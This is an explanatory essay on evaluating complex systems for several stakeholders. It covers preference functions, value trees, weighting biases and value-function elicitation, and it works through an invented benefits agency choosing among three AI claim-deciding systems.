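# Evaluating a complex system for several stakeholders: preference functions, single subjects and whole scenarios

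## What is judged, for whom, and on what evidence

Evaluation is judging how good something is, usually because somebody has to choose. Engineers evaluate processors, doctors evaluate drugs, governments evaluate programmes and bids, and each field has its own methods and vocabulary. People also disagree about the definition. The philosopher Michael Scriven called evaluation "the process of determining the merit, worth, or value of things". In a rival tradition, which Jianfeng Zhan, in *What are the Contributions of This Book*, traces to Cronbach, Stufflebeam and Alkin, evaluation means supplying information for decisions. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) take a view close to the second, in which evaluators inform decisions about the use of AI systems by measuring and anticipating how those systems behave and affect society.

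Complex systems are harder to evaluate because they have many measurable properties, some good and some bad, and they affect people who want different things from them.

### An invented purchase

The case and figures here are invented. A benefits agency is choosing which of three AI systems to buy to help it decide claims.

| System | Cost per year | Cases it gets right | Wrongful denials per 1,000 cases |
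|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 million | 90% | 8 |
| B | 3 million | 94% | 5 |
| C | 4 million | 96% | 2 |

A wrongful denial, the refusal of a claim that should have succeeded, is only one kind of error. System A is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000. Of those errors, 8 are wrongful denials and 92 are other mistakes, such as payments to people who do not qualify. System B makes 55 of these other mistakes, and System C makes 38.

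Three groups have an interest in the purchase. The finance office pays for the system, the caseworkers have to work with its output every day, and the decisions affect the claimants.

### From measurement to choice

Getting from that table to a signed contract takes three steps, which are easy to confuse. First, the agency measures performance, meaning what each system does before anyone judges how desirable that is. For example, B is right in 94% of cases. Next, a particular person or body has to form a preference based on performance, such as that the extra four points over A are worth another million a year. Finally, somebody makes a decision, such as to buy B.

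In *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, Wolfert (2026) expresses the difference between the first two steps in notation. A design $x$ has a list of performances, $F(x) = [f_1(x), \dots, f_I(x)]$; for system A the list would be 2 million, 90% and 8. Only actors have preferences about these performances, so each actor $k$ needs a separate preference function for each performance $i$, written $P_{k,i}(f_i(x))$. This function turns the performance into a number for how much that actor prefers it. The subscript $k$ matters because actors can have opposite preferences about the same performance. In one of Wolfert's examples, an operations team likes a longer project because it leaves room for things to go wrong, while the commercial side wants a shorter one that brings in revenue sooner.

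The steps also need different evidence. In British government practice, according to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), performance figures should come from objective data where possible and otherwise from subject experts, not from the people whose preferences the analysis will represent. One person may serve in both roles but should keep their preferences out of the expert work. The guide cautions against "direct rating", in which people score the options directly, because the score mixes how well an option does with how much the scorer cares. If a caseworker gives system B 40 points out of 100 for accuracy, the score doesn't show whether the caseworker thinks B makes many mistakes or thinks 94% accuracy isn't good enough.

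An older manual, the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), treats the decision as a separate stage because no formal technique can include every relevant judgement, such as those about future changes in the state of the world, the distribution of income and political impact. The agency might find that it prefers C on everything it has counted and still hold back, for example because ministers plan to rewrite the benefit rules next year. The analysis shows what the agency should choose if it sticks to its stated preferences, but someone must still take responsibility for the choice.

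Preferences also enter the first step, through the choice of what to measure, even if they should not affect the figures themselves. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends choosing metrics that follow the organisation's priorities. For a hiring tool that may mean recall, the share of deserving candidates the tool finds; for content moderation it may mean precision, the share of flagged items that deserved the flag. If the benefits agency had counted wrongful payments but not wrongful denials, claimants would have learned very little from its table.

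### Evaluators, decision-makers and stakeholders

The evaluator measures the system and reports the results, and the decision-maker is the person or body that uses them to make a choice. Sometimes the two are the same body, and often the evaluator works for the decision-maker, but they may want different things from a test. Burden and colleagues point out that AI developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to find out whether a system is safe to release, while organisations considering adopting a system use the term for tests of whether it can automate particular tasks. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell the benefits agency that its system had passed a capability evaluation, and the agency might still learn nothing about how well the system handles claims.

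A stakeholder is a person or body with an interest in the outcome, whether or not it has a say in the decision. This can include many parties. *Evaluatology* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a technical report that proposes a general science of evaluation, starts with an organisation buying a computer and counts as stakeholders the organisation, the users, the designers who write the specification and the manufacturers. Evaluators of recommender systems, the software that picks which songs or products to show people, have traditionally focused on the person receiving the recommendation. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) argues for considering the other parties as well. It makes identifying them the first stage of the work, and evaluators may have to return to that stage if they discover a party they had missed.

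Under the Government Analysis Function's approach, the calculation uses only the preferences of "decision stakeholders", a subset whose preferences the analyst formally draws out. The other stakeholders help explain the problem and give expert advice, but can influence the result only through the decision stakeholders. If the agency names the finance office as its only decision stakeholder, the claimants are still stakeholders, but the weight given to the 8 wrongful denials per 1,000 depends on how much the finance office minds them. The Department for Communities and Local Government lists several possible sources for the views an analysis reflects, including ministers, senior officials, experts, public opinion and the people directly affected. It does not choose among them, and asks only that the analyst openly address whose views to use.

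Evaluators have long disagreed about how much they should judge. Zhan reports Alkin's view that the evaluator gathers facts and the decision-maker draws every evaluative conclusion. A stronger view, which goes back to the educationalist Ralph Tyler, is that the evaluator should also reach conclusions, to help the decision-maker. A third view is that the evaluator should take the client's values as given and judge by those alone. Zhan objects that the client is only one stakeholder, and that serving the client is no reason to leave out the others.

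The objection seems right for the benefits agency, where a wrongful denial harms someone other than the client. Alkin's position has a different weakness. If the evaluator stops at the facts, somebody still has to turn them into preferences, and will probably do it informally and out of sight. Keeping the steps apart partly eases this disagreement, because an evaluator can work out which system the finance office would prefer, given what it says it wants, and do the same for the claimants, without endorsing either preference.

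### Subjects and scenarios

The subject is the single thing being judged, and its boundary needs some care when that thing is AI. The Singapore AI Safety Institute distinguishes the model, usually a large language model, from the system around it, which may add document retrieval, input and output filters, and tools the model can operate. A model that ranks well on a public leaderboard can still fail in a product that uses an organisation's own data and rules. The benefits agency is buying whole products, so its subjects are systems A, B and C, and the models inside them matter only for their effect on what the products do.

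"Scenario" is a more troublesome word, because people who evaluate things use it in at least three ways.

"Scenario" can mean a written description of a situation in which someone tries a system out. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) tested AI agents on 15 "evaluation scenarios", which combined five fields, such as healthcare and e-commerce, with three levels of complexity. The simplest scenarios allowed at most 4 conversational turns and the hardest allowed 20. "Test scenario" is a clearer name for these.

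Planners use "scenario" to mean a possible future. The Government Analysis Function suggests scenario planning when the environment is uncertain, so that analysts can concentrate on a few ways things might turn out. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026) formalizes the idea by arranging strategic developments in trees. Each actor ranks the end states by its own preferences, so two governments may prefer different end states in the same tree.

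The remaining sense is an arrangement of several interacting subjects, including people, whose joint outcome the evaluator judges. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) explains that such arrangements are useful because coordination and negotiation do not show up in isolated responses, however many an evaluator collects. The word "scenario" on its own is best kept for this sense.

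The agency could meet all three. It might run system C on 1,000 old claims, where each claim is a test scenario and C is the only subject. It might ask how C would cope if unemployment doubled, which is a possible future. Or it might look at the whole office, where caseworkers accept some of C's recommendations and overrule others, claimants appeal, and the finance office cuts jobs because the software is there. If the agency judges how many people end up with the right payment after all this, it is judging a scenario, and C's 96% is only one part of it.

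Zhan and colleagues build their theory on a similar division, between evaluating a single subject and evaluating complex scenarios. For a single subject, the evaluator applies equivalent evaluation conditions (everything in the test other than the subject) to each candidate, so that differences in the results come from the candidates. For complex scenarios, the evaluator builds a series of simplified models of the real setting and makes sure that each keeps the main characteristics of the one before. By "complex scenarios" they mean realistic settings, which need not involve many subjects. The difficulties they list are mostly those of realism: tangled causes, conditions nobody can control, the effort of covering every possibility, unrelated tasks running simultaneously, and a bias towards common cases. Links between subjects and their surroundings are one of several complications. On their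 account, ordinary hospital use of a single drug would be a complex scenario, even if the patients never met.

A 2025 book by Zhan, Wang and colleagues, also called *Evaluatology*, expands the theory and discusses interaction at greater length. The part that opens with *Basic Evaluation Concepts and Problem Statements* contrasts a drug trial, where each patient's response is independent of the others', with a policy against drug addiction, where participants influence one another and so change the result. It also describes a defence exercise in which every decision by the system under evaluation provokes a counter-move. The policy and the exercise are both scenarios in the sense of several interacting subjects.

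### Why the measurements do not rank the systems

Before bringing in anyone's preferences, the agency can check whether it needs them. The Department for Communities and Local Government defines one option as dominating another if it does at least as well on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. A criterion is one respect in which performance matters to a stakeholder, and the agency has three. C beats B and B beats A on both accuracy and wrongful denials, but the order is reversed on cost. So in each pairing one system is better on two criteria and worse on the third, and no system dominates another.

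The manual considers it unlikely in practice that one option will dominate all the rest. If one does, the manual advises asking whether a losing option has some advantage that nobody listed. This check matters in the agency's case, where C dominates both other options if cost is left out. An evaluator who forgot about cost would consider the decision settled. The Government Analysis Function analyses cost separately from benefits, and so warns against discarding dominated options before cost is considered. Wolfert prefers to list cost as one performance among several. Under either approach, A remains a candidate because it is the cheapest.

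Better measurement would not help the agency choose, because even if it tested the three systems on ten million claims and measured each accuracy to the second decimal place, C would still be the most accurate and the most expensive. The three systems form what specialists call a Pareto set, meaning that no option dominates any of them, and as Wolfert notes, finding the set does not identify which member anyone prefers. Any of the three could come first. A finance office that looked only at cost would choose A, and claimants who looked only at wrongful denials would choose C. Someone would choose B if they thought the first extra million was worth spending for four points of accuracy and three fewer wrongful denials per 1,000, but not the second million, which brings the same reduction in wrongful denials but only two more points of accuracy.

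The theory for handling this comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose consistently between options. The Department for Communities and Local Government traces it to work by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage in the 1940s and 1950s. That work was powerful but gave little direct help with complicated choices. Keeney and Raiffa supplied the practical procedures in 1976. An analyst sets out a table of performances like the agency's, checks whether the criteria are independent of one another, and estimates a function that gives each option a single number, $U$, for its overall value to the decision-maker.

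Zhan and colleagues also need such a function, which they call a value function, and they want the community of evaluators to agree on it. That may suit a published processor benchmark, but it is much less convincing for a purchase where the finance office and the claimants have good reason to disagree. The 2025 book's definition of value as an effect on a particular stakeholder is in effect a concession on this point. In *Basic Evaluation Concepts and Problem Statements*, two stakeholders compare the same pair of processors, one that is fast but uses a lot of power and one that is slower but cheaper to run. Each processor's value to a stakeholder depends partly on that stakeholder's finances.

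In decision analysis, "value function" has a narrower meaning. According to the Government Analysis Function, it describes preferences under certainty and leaves out a person's attitude to risk. Keeney and Raiffa's full method includes uncertainty. A value function in the narrower sense is enough for the invented purchase, because its costs and error rates are given.

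## How stakeholders' interests become criteria

Somebody had to choose the three criteria in the benefits agency's table: cost, accuracy and wrongful denials. A caseworker might have asked for a column on how long it takes to check the software's recommendations. Later calculations can't include a concern that has no column, so the agency needs to settle its criteria before it does any arithmetic.

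### Finding the people affected

A system's users are easier to identify than the people it affects indirectly. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* sorts the parties around a recommender system into six types. Consumers receive the recommendations, providers supply the items, and the "system stakeholder" runs the platform. Upstream stakeholders contribute to what providers supply, as a songwriter does to a singer's track. Downstream stakeholders are affected by what consumers choose, like children whose teachers use software that suggests books. Third parties, such as a government body that polices discrimination in hiring, don't interact with the system but have an interest in how it works.

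In this scheme, someone can pay for a service without being its consumer. In the article's example of a tool that suggests job candidates to recruiters, the company that pays for the search is a downstream stakeholder. At the benefits agency, the caseworkers are the consumers, while the claimants and a landlord waiting for a claimant's rent are downstream.

The article recommends starting with the organisation that runs the system, which usually knows its users and suppliers and whose lawyers know the regulators. Users can then point to people further downstream, and suppliers to people upstream. Interviews with users can stop when new participants raise no new values, goals or ways of using the system. Each round depends on what people in the previous round knew, so this method can miss stakeholders. For example, caseworkers would name claimants but might not think of people who are entitled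 to a benefit and never apply. Searching for similar cases elsewhere can fill some of these gaps. Lack of time and permission may limit consultation more, since the article cites research in which industry practitioners had little leeway to consult widely even when they thought it worthwhile.

### From broad aims to measurable criteria

People often want broad things from a system, such as fairness or value for money, that nobody can measure directly. Decision analysts therefore arrange these aims in a value tree, or objectives hierarchy, with broad aims at the top and measurable criteria at the bottom. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, shows one for comparing traffic plans in the Helsinki area. Its three broad aims are personal service, the environment and socio-economic effects, and below them are ten criteria, including travelling time, pollution and total cost.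 An analyst can build a tree from the top by dividing each aim into narrower ones, or from the bottom by grouping specific concerns.

The agency's tree might look like this:

| Broad aim | Who raised it | Criterion | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within budget | Finance office | Cost | Cost per year |
| Decide claims correctly | Finance office, claimants | Accuracy | Share of cases right |
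| Decide claims correctly | Claimants | Wrongful denials | Wrongful denials per 1,000 cases |
| Keep the work manageable | Caseworkers | Checking time | Minutes to check one recommendation |

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* takes the same route in three steps, from general values to goals specific to the application and then to metrics. One of its examples is a musician on a streaming service who values community and whose goal is to build an audience. Let $A_r$ be the existing audience of artist $r$, meaning everyone who played the artist more than a set number of times in, say, a month. Let $n$ be the number of people outside that audience who received a recommendation for one of the artist's songs and played it to the end. The metric is

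$$m_r = \frac{n}{|A_r|}$$

An artist with 10,000 regular listeners and 500 such newcomers would score 0.05. A high score shows that the service is introducing the artist to people who might join the audience, but not that the audience is growing. The article therefore recommends taking every metric back to the stakeholders, who judge whether it matches their goal and separates good results from bad ones.

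This check matters because a precise indicator can still measure the wrong thing. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, cite a health-care system that used cost as a stand-in for patients' need for care and enrolled too few Black patients. People also give stand-ins the wrong weight. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, describe an experiment on pollution control in which participants gave emission levels too much weight relative to the illness that emissions cause.

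Evaluators need to narrow some worries before they can measure them. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, use the example of a school worried about over-reliance on a chatbot. They first restate the worry as a claim that teachers and students might defer to the chatbot rather than judge for themselves. They then look for behaviour that would reveal this, such as a change in how people review the chatbot's content. If the agency's caseworkers had the same worry, the indicator could be the share of recommendations they accept without opening the file.

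### Testing the set

Marttunen, Haag and colleagues report in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies* that textbooks largely agree on what makes a good set of criteria. The set should cover every important consequence and concern, count nothing twice and be short. Each criterion must be measurable, and any interested person should be able to understand it. If the analyst plans to add up scores, the criteria should also be preferentially independent, meaning that the trade-off someone would accept between two criteria does not depend on how the options perform on the others.

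The agency's original three criteria were incomplete because they included nothing the caseworkers had asked for. If trials then show that checking takes equally long with all three systems, checking time cannot affect the choice, and the agency can leave it out of the calculation. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues point out that such a criterion can still be worth keeping on the list, so that stakeholders can see that somebody considered it.

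The three criteria also seem to count something twice. Every wrongful denial is a case the system got wrong, so it lowers the accuracy figure and then appears again in its own column. The agency could replace accuracy with a count of other mistakes, which is 92 per 1,000 for System A. Alternatively, it could keep accuracy and let the wrongful-denials column stand only for the extra harm of a wrongful denial compared with an ordinary mistake. If every mistake costs $a$ points and a wrongful denial costs a further $b$, the two methods give System A the same loss:

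$$92a + 8(a+b) = 100a + 8b$$

It would be a mistake to assign the full $a+b$ to each wrongful denial and also count the denial in the accuracy figure. The agency keeps its three columns, treating the last as a measure of extra harm.

Keeping the set short is difficult. In the 61 environmental and energy cases that Marttunen, Belton and Lienert reviewed, the trees had between 3 and 51 criteria at the lowest level, and about 15 on average. Specialists describe their own field in detail, and analysts don't like to tell anyone that their concern is unimportant. Some stakeholders add criteria because they expect their favourite option to do well on them. In trees with more than 15 criteria, 71% of the criteria received a weight of 0.05 or less, out of a total of 1. Merging criteria shortens the set, but a merged criterion is harder to score and may hide a difference that somebody cares about.

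### How splitting an aim changes its weight

The shape of the tree can also change the result. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight trees that all had three broad objectives but had between three and six criteria below them. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree with more detail. This "splitting bias" appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat weaker with those based on judgements of whole options. Islam and Biswal found the same bias in an experiment on choosing a school and showed that it could change the ranking of the options.

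One explanation, from Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, is that people start from equal weights and then adjust them too little. In the extreme case, a manager at the agency would make no adjustment at all. With cost, accuracy and wrongful denials on the list, each gets a third of the weight, so the two criteria about correct decisions get two thirds in total. If the agency then splits accuracy into accuracy on housing claims and accuracy on disability claims, each of the four criteria gets a quarter. The weight on cost falls from 33% to 25%, although nothing about the systems or the manager's wishes has changed. This benefits System C, the most accurate and most expensive. If the agency had instead split cost into licences, training and maintenance, System A would have benefited.

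Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that the early evidence for the bias relied on averages over large groups, which tend towards equal weights and don't describe what any one person did. The objection was fair, but Pöyhönen reports a further experiment in which individuals' own weights also changed with the structure of the tree. She attributes this to people using numbers mainly to express an order of importance. Someone who gives ten points to the most important criterion, nine to the next and eight to the one after will give a branch more points in total when it has more criteria.

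This applies most directly when people weight every criterion at once. They can instead weight the broad aims first and then divide each aim's weight among its criteria, but then a large branch tends to have the opposite problem. If the manager gives half the weight to cost and half to correct decisions, wrongful denials get 25%, but only about 17% after the agency splits accuracy in two. Nearly all the cases in the 2018 review used this second method. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights that allowed a comparison, criteria in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than those in the largest. This is consistent with a bias but doesn't prove one, because nobody knows what weights the participants would have given without the tree's influence.

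Warning people about the bias helps only somewhat. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training on local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. The 2018 review lists their study among those where the bias appeared even though participants were told to avoid it. Pöyhönen is more hopeful, reporting that people who understood the method better showed less bias. Some analysts hide the detailed criteria until people have weighted the broad aims. The agency could also collect weights both ways and ask people to explain any large difference. If it is buying by public tender, it should do this early, because it has to publish its criteria before the bids arrive.

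### Applying the steps to AI systems

Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University, have put more of this into practice than most. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, they began with a worksheet of six elements: the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts (good and bad), and the measures of performance. The worksheet lists direct users, such as a loan officer, separately from indirect users, such as loan applicants.

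The team piloted the worksheet with experts in health care, content moderation and intelligence analysis, and then used it to interview 17 experts from the US financial sector. The interviews produced six use cases, including writing credit memos, filing reports of suspicious activity and supporting call-centre staff. The team then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to expand these into 107 test scenarios in three steps. The model first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then filled in the users, outcomes, benefits, risks and metrics. Finally, it wrote a short story of the system in use and an objective for "red teamers", testers who try to make a system fail. People reviewed the output after each step and adjusted the prompts.

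The team has tried the worksheet and the expansion, but it has not yet formally tested its checklist for judging whether a test scenario is ready to use, and the paper reports no evaluation of an AI system with the 107. The bigger limitation is whose interests the team collected. The experts came mostly from very large institutions, and every use case they offered was internal. When asked for their "top" uses, they mostly chose ones that promised productivity or efficiency. Loan applicants have a place on the worksheet, but none of them filled it in. If the benefits agency used the same procedure and interviewed only its own managers, it would describe claimants' interests only as those managers imagine them.

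Mondal and Bhardwaj put more weight on differences between stakeholders. Their framework has four stages: map the stakeholders and their goals, choose what to measure for each, predict how the system will change people's abilities over time, and then measure the change. They define utility as

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

where $C$ is a list of measures of how well a particular stakeholder can pursue a particular goal in a particular setting. "Before" can mean the person's ability before they ever used the system, which shows lasting change, or their ability without help at the same moment, which shows how much the system is assisting them.

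In one example, an invented company is deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that the assistant passes 89% of a standard set of programming tests and that engineers finish tickets 32% faster with it. The framework separates five groups: senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, engineering managers, and the software's end users. The illustrative scores are +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers, who may fail to develop their own skills, and −0.5 for security review, and a single average would hide the losses.

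Those scores are made up, and the framework and its three supporting tools are proposals. The tools are a data collection plan that an organisation registers before deployment, simulated users, and metrics for particular groups that take few resources. The paper also reviews 28 past deployments, including a hospital system that did well in internal validation and then missed 67% of sepsis cases. The review is good evidence that test scores can mislead, but it can't show that this framework would have caught the failures.

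Mondal and Bhardwaj also respond to the objection that choosing stakeholders and measures is too subjective. They argue that people who build ordinary benchmarks make such choices too, without stating them, and that registering the choices in advance lets others inspect them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks benchmarks are neutral, but it does not settle which choices are right, since two teams could openly register different maps of the same company. Even so, their definition exposes a gap in the benefits agency's table, which has no "before" column. Without knowing how many claims caseworkers wrongly deny today, nobody can tell whether System A's 8 per 1,000 would be an improvement.

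The recommender-system method is the least tested of these procedures. Its examples from music, education and hiring are all hypothetical, and each follows a single stakeholder and a single metric. The education example, which correlates students' final grades with how often they accept the software's recommendations, shows why a trial would be useful. Hard-working students might both accept more recommendations and get better grades, even if the recommendations were useless.

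### Whose values should count

Someone still has to decide which people to ask and whose answers go into the tree. *Stakeholder Involvement in Evaluation*, a review of three decades of the *American Journal of Evaluation*, describes growing attention to stakeholder involvement and several distinct approaches to it. These approaches reflect an old dispute about the evaluator's role.

The best argument for adopting the client's values, the view Zhan rejects, is accountability. The agency answers to ministers, who answer to voters, while nobody elected the evaluator. Michael Quinn Patton's "utilization-focused evaluation" adds a practical argument, that people are more likely to act on an evaluation if it addresses questions they care about. Patton would have the evaluator work with specific intended users, not necessarily just those who pay for the study, and let their values frame it.

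Scriven wanted the evaluator to judge independently, because a client usually hopes for a particular answer and a product can meet all its maker's aims and still be bad for the people who use it. He therefore proposed "goal-free" evaluation, in which the evaluator avoids learning a programme's official goals and compares its actual effects with the needs of the people it affects. Needs are partly a matter of fact. A claimant who can't pay the rent after a wrongful denial is harmed whether or not the finance office lists that harm. But facts about need don't determine how much the agency should spend to prevent one more such denial, and an evaluator who sets that figure alone is imposing their own preference.

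Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln, in *Fourth Generation Evaluation* (1989), made the evaluator a negotiator who collects each group's claims and concerns, puts them to the other groups, and works towards agreement on whatever remains in dispute. The case for this is strongest where reasonable people hold different values and there is no neutral way to rank them. Discussion can also change what people want, as when a finance officer learns what an appeal costs the agency. The obvious difficulty is unequal power, since claimants who depend on the agency for their income are not negotiating with it as equals and may agree to something that is bad for them. *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, which also favours deliberation, acknowledges this problem and refers readers to political science for help.

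Who takes part can matter as much as how they discuss the aims. In the 2018 review's cases that had both environmental and economic aims, the environmental aims received an average weight of 0.38 and the economic aims 0.22. The review suggests this may be because few of the participants would have had to pay for the projects.

Scriven's position seems the strongest on the choice of criteria. If the evaluator includes wrongful denials against the client's wishes, the client can still give them zero weight and defend that choice publicly, but if the evaluator leaves them out, nobody can weigh them. The argument is weaker for the weights, because the evaluator has no special authority to set them. The agency would do better to keep its three groups' answers about weights separate until it has chosen a rule for combining them.

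## Turning one measurement into a preference

The agency's criteria use different units, and none of the figures measures how much anybody cares about a difference between the systems. One caseworker might think that 94% accuracy is almost as good as 96%, while another might think it is barely better than 90%. To find out, an analyst takes one person and one criterion at a time and asks how much the differences matter to that person.

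### Value functions

A value function, written $v$, turns performance on one criterion into a score. The analyst picks two reference levels and gives the worse one 0 and the better one 100. When the criterion is accuracy, the agency can use the lowest and highest figures on offer, so that $v(90) = 0$ and $v(96) = 100$. System B's 94% will score between them.

Endpoints like these depend on which systems are for sale. *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (Morton and Fasolo, 2009) calls this a "local scale". Analysts can instead choose endpoints that don't depend on the available systems, such as the lowest acceptable accuracy and a target. The Government Analysis Function also lets analysts give scores below 0 or above 100, so that they don't have to reject an option just because it falls outside the range. If every percentage point of accuracy had the same value,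 a fourth system with 88% accuracy would score −33.

The zero on this scale is arbitrary, like zero on the Celsius scale, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that System A's accuracy is worthless. Only the differences between scores carry meaning. Statisticians call this an interval scale. Suppose again that every point of accuracy has the same value. If 90% accuracy scores 0 and 96% scores 100, Systems A, B and C score 0, 67 and 100. If 80% scores 0 and 100% scores 100, they score 50, 70 and 80. B's score is 1.4 times A's on the second scale, but that ratio is undefined on the first because A scores 0. On both scales, the step from A to B is twice as big as the step from B to C.

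Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, give the formal version. A "measurable" value function has to get two things right. A higher score must go to whatever the person prefers, and a bigger difference in scores must go to whatever the person regards as a bigger improvement:

$$v(x') - v(y') \ge v(x'') - v(y'')$$

exactly when going from $y'$ to $x'$ is at least as big an improvement as going from $y''$ to $x''$. In their example, a young doctor scores five cities where she might work: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. For her, moving from Chicago to Los Angeles (25 points) is a bigger improvement than moving from Los Angeles to Boston (20 points). If an analyst squared all the scores and divided them by 100, the cities would stay in the same order, but the first move would be worth about 14 points and the second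 still 20. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does no such damage.

Some authors, including de Neufville in *Evaluating and Choosing Preferred Projects*, from his course at MIT, use "value function" for a rule that only ranks options. The agency needs more than a ranking because it will have to weigh differences in accuracy against differences in cost.

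Economists have long been suspicious of the idea that one improvement can be "bigger" than another. Mark Machina wrote that if asked to compare improvements this way, he would ask what the question meant, because no choice a person could make would reveal the answer. Smith and Dyer discuss a reply that uses money. If the doctor would be just as happy with 100,000 dollars a year in Los Angeles as with 120,000 in Ann Arbor, then Los Angeles is worth 20,000 dollars a year to her, and she can price the other cities the same way. This gives the comparison a concrete meaning, but it requires that her price for a city stay the same however much she earns. It also requires someone who is used to thinking about the money, and the agency's caseworkers don't manage its budget. In Dyer's experience, people willingly compare improvements without any mention of money.

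### Common shapes

A graph of a value function has performance along the bottom and the score up the side. The shape shows where improvement matters most.

| Shape | What further improvement is worth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | The same at every level | Each wrongful denial avoided spares one more claimant |
| Flattening | Less and less | Extra helpings at lunch |
| S-shaped | Little, then a lot, then little again | Software speed, between "insufficient" and "good enough" |
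| Peaked at a target | Something up to the target, then less than nothing | Salt in food |
| Cut off at a threshold | Nothing until performance reaches the threshold | A driving test with a pass mark of 70 |

The Government Analysis Function considers flattening curves quite common. In its invented example of a crisis response centre, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls per hour adds 50 points, but raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The lunch, salt and driving-test examples come from de Neufville, who also points out cases where the curve gets steeper, such as a network that becomes more useful as more people join.

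*Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab and Garlan, 2021) suggests the S-shaped curve for software that adjusts itself while running. Stakeholders name one range of performance that is insufficient and another that is good enough, and the curve rises between them. The paper leaves how to find these ranges to future work.

Peaked curves do not fit the strict academic definition, under which more is always better or always worse, but the Government Analysis Function reports that many practitioners allow them. Cut-offs need more caution. Suppose the caseworkers decide that a system below 92% is useless because they would have to check everything it does, and that anything above 92% is fine. A would then score 0, and B and C would both score 100. A system measured at 91.9% would also score 0, but a slightly different set of test cases could have put it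 at 92.1% and given it a score of 100.

### Finding the curve by bisection

Bisection, also called midvalue splitting, is a common way to draw the curve. The analyst looks for the level of performance that is halfway up in value, which need not be halfway along in performance. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, describe the steps, which would go like this for a caseworker at the agency:

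1. The analyst sets $v(90) = 0$ and $v(96) = 100$.
2. The analyst suggests a level in between, say 93%, and asks which is worth more, the step from 90% to 93% or the step from 93% to 96%. The caseworker picks the first step, so the analyst tries a lower level. At 92% the caseworker finds the two steps equally valuable, so $v(92) = 50$.
3. The analyst splits each half in the same way. The caseworker puts the midpoint of the lower half at 91% and that of the upper half at 94%, so $v(91) = 25$ and $v(94) = 75$.
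4. As a check, the analyst asks whether the step from 91% to 92% is worth as much as the step from 92% to 94%. If it isn't, the caseworker reconsiders the first midpoint.

The analyst then joins the points with straight lines, which the Government Analysis Function considers adequate in most cases. System B scores 75 for accuracy. It would have scored 67 if every percentage point of accuracy had counted equally, because 94% is two thirds of the way from 90% to 96%. The extra 8 points reflect the caseworker's view that the first improvements over A matter most. The scores of A and C can't change because they are the endpoints.

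These questions assume that the caseworker can judge accuracy without thinking about the other criteria. Smith and Dyer show how this can fail with the example of someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the square root of its length in years, with spending held constant. If an analyst asks this person which quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6. But by the textbook definition, the midpoint is the quality at which the person would give up as many years for the lower half of the improvement as for the upper half. With 50 years to live, this person would give up 40 of them to go either from 0.2 to 0.447 or from 0.447 to 1, so the midpoint is 0.447. An analyst who uses 0.6 and then adds up scores may rank the options in the wrong order.

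The two answers differ because better health is worth more to this person in a longer life. They agree if an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Dyer and Sarin (1979) built this condition, called difference independence, into their theory in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*. Smith and Dyer complain that analysts often rely on it without saying so. In a US Air Force study comparing 43 proposed systems on 134 criteria, project teams agreed on the shape of each curve before filling in the points. Without such a condition, the shape of a curve has no definite meaning, because a straight line and a logarithmic curve can describe the same preferences between options. The agency would have this problem if its systems differed in how many claims they could handle, since an extra point of accuracy helps more people when the system decides more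 claims.

For its remaining calculations the agency will use straight lines, which need only the two reference levels and which anybody can check:

$$v(x) = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{worst}}}$$

| System | Cost score | Accuracy score | Wrongful denials score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 67 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Straight lines are a simplification. In *Can a linear value function explain choices*, Korhonen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2012) had people choose between pairs of options that differed on two criteria. A straight-line model fitted all the choices of only a few people, but it fitted most people's choices after the team removed a suitable 10% of the answers. This is fairly encouraging, although almost any model will fit better if you choose which answers to remove. For the agency, a straight line is easiest to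 justify for wrongful denials, where each one avoided spares one more person. It is harder to justify for accuracy, where the caseworker has just given B 75.

### Value and utility

Keeney and Raiffa's method uses a utility function when outcomes are uncertain. Unlike a value function, a utility function includes attitude to risk, and analysts find the function by asking people about gambles.

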